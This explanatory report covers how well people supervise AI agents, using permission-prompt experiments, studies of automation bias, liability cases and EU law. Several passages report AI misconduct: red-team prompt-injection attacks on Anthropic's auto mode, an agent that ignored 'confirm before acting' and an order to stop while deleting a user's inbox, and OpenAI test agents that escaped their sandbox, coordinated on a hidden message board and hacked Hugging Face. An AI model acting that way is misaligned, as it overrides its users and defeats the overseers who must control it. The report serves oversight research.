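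Caution partly reflects the habits that Anthropic had in mind when it wrote of a deployment overhang, but it also has a sound statistical basis. To be 95% sure that an agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000, a company has to observe about 3,000 cases in a row without one. (The chance that an agent with exactly that error rate would get through 3,000 cases cleanly is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.)

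A company needs good reviewers to check all 3,000 cases properly before it can decide whether to stop using human review. It has to repeat at least part of this check for each new model. A refund desk with 900 cases a day can finish in less than a week. A clinic that sees 250 suitable patients a month needs a year, and by then the supplier will probably have replaced the model.

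## How well do people catch an agent's mistakes, and what helps?

In the largest experiment so far, people who approved an agent's actions one at a time let most dangerous commands through, while an automated check stopped nearly nine in ten. People catch more mistakes when a prompt explains an action's consequences, or when a mistake causes a visible failure. Most other remedies researchers suggest are untested.

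### One dangerous command among many

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The same commands also went to the auto mode classifier, which allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

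| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Together they would have blocked 89.6%, because the testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed.

The testers and auto mode made up for each other's misses less than one would expect. The testers blocked 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. At their usual rate of 13.6%, they would have blocked about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognize too.

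This makes a manual check on top of auto mode hard to justify for most actions. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a person spends six seconds on each prompt, which costs 5 cents at $30 an hour. Without auto mode, checking pays for itself if a dangerous command would cost the company more than about $370. With auto mode, that threshold rises to about $8,800. A company might still want a person to approve changes to its live customer database, but not every file edit.

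The testers also did worse as sessions got longer. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached the later prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

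The checkpoint formula gives a 42% chance of success for a catch rate of 13.6%, but this is only an illustration. The catch rate in the formula should be the chance that a reviewer notices and repairs an ordinary mistake somewhere in the last ten steps, whereas the testers only had to refuse one blatant command. Someone who approves a dangerous command out of habit might still notice a wrong refund total, while a classifier designed to block destructive commands might miss it.

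### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a decision to justify. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. People protecting their own work would probably be more careful. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Their experience is unclear too. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article but, according to Willison, "paid developers" in the caption of its chart. A tester who had rarely used a command line might not have understood what she was approving.

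The most important missing figure is how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included at least one block, but not how many of those blocks were mistakes.

The exact percentages therefore won't carry over to other workplaces. But auto mode caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did, and only very large flaws in the experiment could reverse that result. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

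### What the usage data add

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't show this, since most commands are probably harmless. People reject 39% of plans, which is better evidence that they pay more attention when they have a real choice to make. But the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch mistakes, because a user may reject a good plan when she prefers another approach.

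Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The users had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action that caused it. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

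These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. For example, if the systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 260 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, each group of 10,000 would contain about six sessions with serious harm, and auto mode would be no safer. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier. However, the comparison may understate auto mode's safety in one respect, because Claude runs for longer without stopping, so auto mode sessions probably contain more actions that could go wrong.

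Two outside organizations worked with Anthropic to test auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, added artificial attacks to records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had kept secret for the second round, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

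Trajectory Labs tested agents against malicious instructions hidden in material they read, such as web pages, trying 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with the permission checks switched off. The models themselves provided nearly all of the protection, so the result is weak evidence of how much auto mode adds. Attacks unlike those in either test may still succeed.

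### Do people do better with rules they set themselves?

Many people who use agents are not programmers and would struggle to judge a technical command. They might do better if, before the work starts, they could decide in plain language what the agent may do.

Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterward. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

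One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. People in the third group first set standing rules for whether the assistant could always act, had to ask or could never act in four cases: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Standing rules |
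|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, with setup |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After Yan adjusted for differences between the actions and their order, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but this gap is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

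The rules failed because most of them, 114 of 140, left the decision to the participants by requiring the assistant to ask. Participants approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions referred to them this way. The "always" rules let through another 15, bringing the total to 148. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 without any further decision.

Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked nothing they needed that day. The choice was reasonable because they couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule. Before the simulation, participants had also said which of several example actions they would never want an assistant to take. When an "ask" rule later brought up 56 such actions, they still approved 24.

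People with rules approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Yan's data can't explain this. Having rules may have made people feel already protected. The most cautious people may also have chosen "never", leaving more of the prompts to less cautious people. That could explain some of the higher approval rate, but not why rules gave weaker protection overall, because the 39.6% includes everything that "never" rules blocked.

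The blocking rate in this study may understate how often people noticed actions they had not asked for. In the group that decided on every action, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. They had not asked for the call, but they may have noticed it and liked the idea. The study was also a simulation of about 11 minutes with imaginary money. Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, which weakens the random assignment, but the result was similar in the original sample.

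The study supports the conclusion that a rule protects people only when it decides the question in advance. Anyone who chooses "ask" as a cautious middle option is relying on herself to refuse when the agent asks.

### Why do mistakes get past people?

Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they judged every action, while Anthropic's testers blocked under 14% of dangerous commands. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since "read recent bank transactions" is easier to understand than a line of code. Rarity probably matters too. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command after approving a series of ordinary ones, and bad actions are even rarer in real work.

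People also miss mistakes more often when the effects aren't visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the automated checks fail, and sometimes had a silent fault that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent faults, even when highly confident. They had usually checked something, but either their checks were too general to reveal the fault or they misread evidence of it.

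Dissanayake and colleagues had first interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described long sessions of replying "yes", "no" or "fix this" and caring only about the final result. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Some knew they were being careless and thought the task didn't deserve more effort, but others noticed only afterwards. One started checking again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

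For much the same reason, Bainbridge recommended machines that fail obviously. If an online shop wants its programmers to catch wrong refunds, an automated test with a known correct total would probably help more than a reminder to review carefully, because the test makes a silent mistake visible.

Experienced people also take shortcuts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both habits save time and usually work, but agents sometimes depart from their plans or write faulty tests.

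Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They suggest this could get worse if a company trains its model on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened. Their evidence for the wider claim is also mixed. It includes developers' own reports and studies of people using AI for other work, such as writing essays. Clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya seemed to improve with an AI tool that checked decisions they had already made, so the effect probably depends on how people and software share the task.

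The term "automation bias" groups together several of these failures that need different solutions. A tired reviewer needs fewer prompts, while one who doesn't understand the command needs a better explanation. A reviewer who understands the command but trusts the agent too much needs evidence that the agent could be wrong.

### Prompts that state the consequences

The clearest measured improvement comes from giving people more information about what they are approving. An action can look harmless on its own and still break the user's instructions. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoice details into a file and, several steps later, asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in a normal approval prompt would show the problem.

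*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
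| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests with the last kind of prompt as with a short description. In the invoice example, that prompt would quote the original instruction and state that the attachment contains full invoice details. It did not call the action forbidden, so participants still had to decide whether it was.

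Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence instead of leaving people to work it out from a log cut unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so it may have made no difference to safety. It did make decisions slightly faster. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

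Better prompts slow people down. A hundred decisions would take about 55 minutes with the last design and 27 minutes with the first. People also refused legitimate requests slightly more often. The participants were unpaid volunteers who saw a bad request half the time, and someone who sees one a month will probably read less carefully. The last design is therefore better suited to a few important decisions than to every command.

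The software that writes the warning can also be wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested theirs separately, and it detected 107 of 120 violations. When it blocked suspicious actions without asking anyone, one agent carried out unauthorized actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. The agents in this test ran on small, older models and the attacks were scripted, so real results could differ. But if software can identify violations well enough to warn a person, a company should consider letting it block the clearest cases.

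### Checkpoints during a task

Many agents show people their work only at the end. If the third of sixteen steps went wrong, the user has to find that step, explain the correction and wait while the agent repeats the rest. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a method for placing checkpoints where they save the most time. For each possible checkpoint, it calculates

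checking time + Σ (chance that the first mistake is at step m) × (time to find it, correct it and redo the work)

and adds the expected time for the rest of the task. The method works backward from the end of the task and chooses the checkpoints with the lowest total. It recommends more checks when the agent is unreliable or slow to redo its work, and fewer when checking takes a long time.

Zhou and colleagues tested checkpoints with 48 people who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checkpoints cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. Each check was also quicker because people had fewer steps to consider, and 81% of participants preferred checkpoints to a single check at the end.

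The time checkpoints saved depended on when the agent made its mistake. They cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, saved almost nothing when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. If a company can include only one check before the end, it should probably come early.

The experiment measured how long people took, but not what share of the mistakes they caught. Most participants thought that checkpoints reduced errors, but nobody tested this. Six of the seven tasks each person did contained a mistake, so the result mainly shows how much time checkpoints save when the agent makes a mistake. Frequent checkpoints would mostly waste time with an agent that succeeds nineteen times in twenty.

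Checkpoints are also more valuable if some mistakes can't be undone, a factor the time calculation leaves out. A shop should have someone check a batch of 400 customer refunds before the agent sends it, even if checking takes longer on average than fixing mistakes afterward.

### Clearer records of the agent's work

Agents usually keep a log of their steps for people to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, with 12 people in each, on how well such logs work for an agent that uses a web browser.

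In the first study, people found the standard log long and repetitive, and they missed small mistakes that changed the result. When they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, the answer was wrong in ten of the twelve completed attempts. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the cart contained two.

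The final study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found mistakes faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed a mistake, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. Still, a company that judged the new display only by speed and users' confidence would consider it a clear success and miss that accuracy had hardly changed.

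People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. Displays that emphasized the overall process encouraged this reasoning. Reviewers should therefore check the result against a source outside the agent's account where they can, such as the aquarium's own price list.

### Would fewer prompts help?

Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate in Anthropic's sessions. Even early in a session, the testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands, so more than four in five would still have got through if everyone had stayed that alert throughout. The catch rate did decline during the sessions, which suggests that people would be more alert if they saw fewer prompts.

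Yan's study includes a small direct test of whether showing people fewer prompts helps. In the second group, the model cut the prompts from 18 to 10 but still showed people every overreach action. They blocked 53.9% of overreach, compared with 59.6% for those who saw all 18 prompts. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. Cutting 200 prompts a day to 20 could have a larger effect, but nobody seems to have measured that.

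Fewer prompts save people time, but they make the work safer only if something else checks the actions people no longer see, or if people use the saved time to review the rest more carefully.

### Approving a plan first

Approving a plan is a popular alternative to approving every step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes ACE, a research system in which a person makes a single decision on an abstract plan. Devin, a commercial coding agent, prompts people to approve its plan and later its finished code change. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that planning with the agent was one of their four main ways of supervising it.

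There are good reasons to expect plan approval to help. Users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that they read the plans. A plan also comes at the start, when a misunderstanding is easiest to correct. These reasons justify testing plan approval, but they don't show that it catches more mistakes.

There is little direct evidence, and it is not very encouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which helping to plan did not lead people to trust an agent appropriately. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that use a computer, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than their ability to correct them. A good plan may therefore prevent some mistakes without making people any better at catching the rest.

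Reviewing a plan also can't catch mistakes that the agent makes later, while carrying it out. "Refund the delivery charge on affected orders" may be what the shop wants, but the agent can still pick the wrong orders. Someone who has approved the plan needs another check before the money goes out.

### Agents that ask when they are unsure

Some researchers also propose that agents show when they are uncertain, so that people can concentrate on those cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists this, plan reviews and warnings about irreversible actions as alternatives to approving each action. Hossain and colleagues suggest that when their monitor lacks the evidence to judge an action, it should send the case to a person and state what is missing.

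The technology company Cognizant already does something similar. Its agents check other agents' work and call in a person when a transaction falls outside the expected scope, according to TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. Cognizant doesn't report how many mistakes this prevents.

People can still approve an action they should reject when an agent asks at the right moment. The model in Yan's second group referred all seven overreach actions to people, who approved 46% of them. The Waymo taxi in Austin also asked the relevant question about the school bus but received a wrong answer. Yan's prompts described the action without explaining why the model had referred it. Adding a reason, such as "you didn't ask for this purchase", might help people catch more mistakes and would be easy to test.

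Asking also doesn't catch mistakes the agent is confident about, so someone still has to review a random sample of the work it did without asking.

### Planting mistakes to test the reviewers

Airport security systems sometimes add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags to check whether screeners are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for people who supervise agents. A company would plant known mistakes in the agent's work, and a reviewer who missed too many could take a break, switch tasks or get more training.

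Nobody seems to have measured whether planting fake bad actions helps reviewers catch more of an agent's mistakes. It could help because reviewers would see bad actions more often, which would give them a reason to keep looking. It would also let a company measure its reviewers' catch rate, which most companies don't know. The main practical requirement is that a fake action does nothing if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic's experiment met this requirement by changing only the text on the screen.

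A refund desk with 900 cases a day could plant 9 false claims a day, or 180 in a month of 20 working days. If the staff caught 90 of them, the company could be fairly confident that the staff's catch rate for that kind of claim was between 43% and 57%. With only 20 planted claims and 10 catches, the range would be roughly 30% to 70%, which is too wide to distinguish a careful team from a careless one. Small teams would therefore need months to learn much about any one reviewer.

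The result would apply only to the kinds of mistakes the company planted. If every fake claim had a mismatched photo, staff would learn to check photos and might ignore wrong totals. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the scores to judge employees. Staff who feared a bad score might refuse doubtful but valid claims, so a company should also plant some unusual valid claims and count how many of those its staff refuse.

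Mitchell and colleagues list other ideas drawn from research on automation, including regular breaks, rotation between tasks and practice without AI. They also suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, roughly as Penda's clinicians did. A company can easily try most of these ideas on one team before adopting them everywhere.

Reviewers also need permission to say no. Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, told TechTarget that firms often give human reviewers no authority to stop anything, and that nobody will intervene if they get punished for it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets that reward volume. If the shop pays its refund staff a bonus based on how many claims they clear, an employee loses money each time she stops to open a photo.

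## What happens when human supervision fails, and who is responsible?

When supervision fails, the person closest to the machine often takes the blame, even if someone else decided what she could see, how long she had to act and whether anyone checked that she was paying attention. In four cases since 2018, a system did harm while people were supposed to be in control, and the supervision failed for a different reason each time.

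### A safety driver who was not watching

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

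The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, for example as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Each time, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second at this point, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the driver to brake.

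The car's inward-facing camera showed Vasquez looking toward the bottom of the center console for nearly a third of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds without a break, and her phone was streaming a television show the whole time. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a different phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. She looked up about a second before the impact, too late to avoid it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

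The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for not dealing with *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop monitoring a system closely when it rarely fails. She had completed this test route 73 times with the software driving.

Uber had also removed several protections. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of drivers. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

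Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023 (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023), and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The company withdrew its self-driving cars from Arizona, and the governor banned it from testing there.

### An instruction that nothing enforced

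In 2026, a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to, as Yan recounts.

She had asked for an approval gate but hadn't installed one. Her instruction was only text in a conversation, which a model can misread, give too little weight or lose when the software shortens a long conversation. A real gate is built into the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, so the agent can't get past it even if the model misreads or loses the instruction.

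Her order to stop had the same weakness, because it worked only if the agent obeyed. A reliable stop control shuts down the program or cuts off its access to the account. The owner also has to be able to reach it quickly, since an agent can delete hundreds of emails while the owner looks for the right computer.

The researcher chose the agent and gave it access to her real inbox, so some of the responsibility was hers. But if this can happen to somebody who works on AI safety, it can happen to most other users too. The developers of such an agent could require approval for deletions by default, or have it move messages to a folder from which the user can restore them.

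### Doctors who signed without reading

At Cigna, an American health insurer, doctors signed off on denials too quickly to have reviewed the cases. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) describes a system called PxDx that compared each patient's test or treatment with the diagnosis and flagged combinations Cigna did not cover. A doctor then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

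PxDx matches codes against a list and is not an agent, and Cigna says it does not use AI. But a company could have people sign off on an agent's work in the same way. Vasquez failed to do the job Uber had given her, while Cigna's doctors seem to have used the process as the company intended. Better training or more attentive doctors would not have helped much, because nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

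Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the check takes place after treatment, so nobody is refused care. That is a fair point about care, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

Cigna could also argue that a careful reading would rarely change the result when the codes don't match. But a doctor's signature suggests that someone with medical training considered the case. If the argument is right, it is a reason to say openly that software makes these decisions and to give patients an easy way to challenge them.

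Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether Cigna had done anything wrong.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had told them to do this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and OpenAI's longer technical report show that staff had seen signs of trouble since May.

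| Date | What people at OpenAI could see | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
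| July 5 | Signs that an intruder had taken administrator control of a shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's public announcement of a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert, then stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's records | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

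The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until a week later. By then, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

People noticed the activity and investigated it, so inattention alone doesn't explain the failure. The responders on June 27 worked out what the agents were doing, but nobody seems to have connected that with what another team had seen a month earlier. It's easy to assume an alert is no longer a problem once someone has explained it.

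OpenAI normally uses automated monitors to read the reasoning that models write down as they work, but the monitors were not running on these tests. The company says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is sensible because uncertainty now stops a test instead of letting it continue. Speed also matters because the agents developed a general method of cheating on the test within four hours, as Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But the June 27 alert was correct, and the responders mistakenly thought it did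 not matter much. The new rule would have helped only if the system had rated that alert as severe. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which might have made more difference in June.

Nearly everything known about what OpenAI's staff saw comes from OpenAI itself. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, for an independent investigation, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it covered only July 7 to 13. The investigators took no payment, and their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behavior but not OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August after the investigators pointed out gaps. Even so, no outsider has checked why the test continued after June 27.

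OpenAI attributes the late response to weaknesses in its processes and does not single out any employee. Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena, and other states have asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can take the moral and legal blame when such a system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She coined the term *moral crumple zone* by analogy with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

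Elish argues that in a moral crumple zone, people misplace responsibility by assigning it to someone who had only limited control over the system's behavior. This is a more careful claim than the one people often attribute to her, that blame falls on whoever had the least control. The operator may still have made a real mistake.

The Uber case fits Elish's version better than the popular one. In the last few seconds, Vasquez had more control than anyone else because she had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road. But she had almost no control over Uber's decisions in the preceding months about how many people sat in the car, whether anyone reviewed the videos and whether the Volvo could brake by itself.

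At the sentencing, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer said that with only one employee in the car, a crash was a matter of when, not if. They could both be right. Uber employed 254 of these drivers in Tempe. If each had just a 1% chance per year of looking away at a critical moment, there would be a 92% chance each year that at least one of them would. Uber therefore couldn't reasonably assume that all 254 would pay attention, even if each driver could reasonably promise to.

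Uber's changes after the crash are the best evidence of how much control it had, because Vasquez couldn't have made any of them herself. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car again and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

The NTSB listed Uber's failures at length and addressed its recommendations to the company, regulators and the state of Arizona, rather than treating Vasquez as a crumple zone. By law, the NTSB does not assign blame, and a probable cause is not a legal verdict. The criminal case fits Elish's description better, because only the driver was convicted. This may be partly because it is easier to prove that a person looked away than that a company's safety culture amounted to a crime. Some of the clearest evidence of what Vasquez had done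 wrong came from cameras that Uber had barely used to supervise its drivers.

The same could happen to the remote assistant who gave a Waymo taxi the wrong answer about a school bus, or to a programmer who approves a destructive command after approving two hundred harmless ones. An investigation of either case should also examine who designed the question, how much time the person had to answer, and whether the company knew how often people in that job answered wrongly.

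### What does Article 14 require?

The European Union's AI Act gives the companies that build and use AI systems some responsibility for making supervision work. Article 14 applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who qualifies for public benefits. The *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

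As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

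Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system (the *deployer*) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A firm that punishes its reviewers for refusing cases would have trouble meeting that standard.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching faces in a crowd. For these, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

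These requirements would address some failures much better than others. A working stop control would have helped the researcher with her inbox. The requirement to be aware of automation bias would help much less, because a driver who knows that people lose concentration will still lose it on her seventy-fourth trip around the same loop. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of mistakes that supervisors must catch. "Effectively" could be read as requiring evidence that supervisors catch mistakes, but a company might claim that a manual, a training course and a stop button are enough. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much proof to require.

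The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them until December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

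### When does a human decision count?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

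The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a company could have an employee click a button at the end and argue that a human made the decision. European data protection authorities reject this argument in their guidelines. They say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

The European Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit rating agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

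The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the ruling, whether Article 22 covers the score depends on how much the score influences what a human does later in the process. That human's involvement does not automatically take the score outside the article.

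An insurer in Europe whose doctors signed denials after 1.2 seconds would therefore have a hard time arguing that the doctors had made the decisions. Less extreme cases will be harder to judge, because the ruling sets no threshold for what counts as a strong influence. With a loan officer, for example, a court would learn more from how long she spends on each file, whether she looks at information the software didn't use, and what happens when she disagrees with it than from how often she agrees.

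Article 22 also covers only decisions with serious effects on a person. It probably doesn't cover an agent that refuses to refund a coffee grinder or one that deletes its owner's emails.

### Can oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

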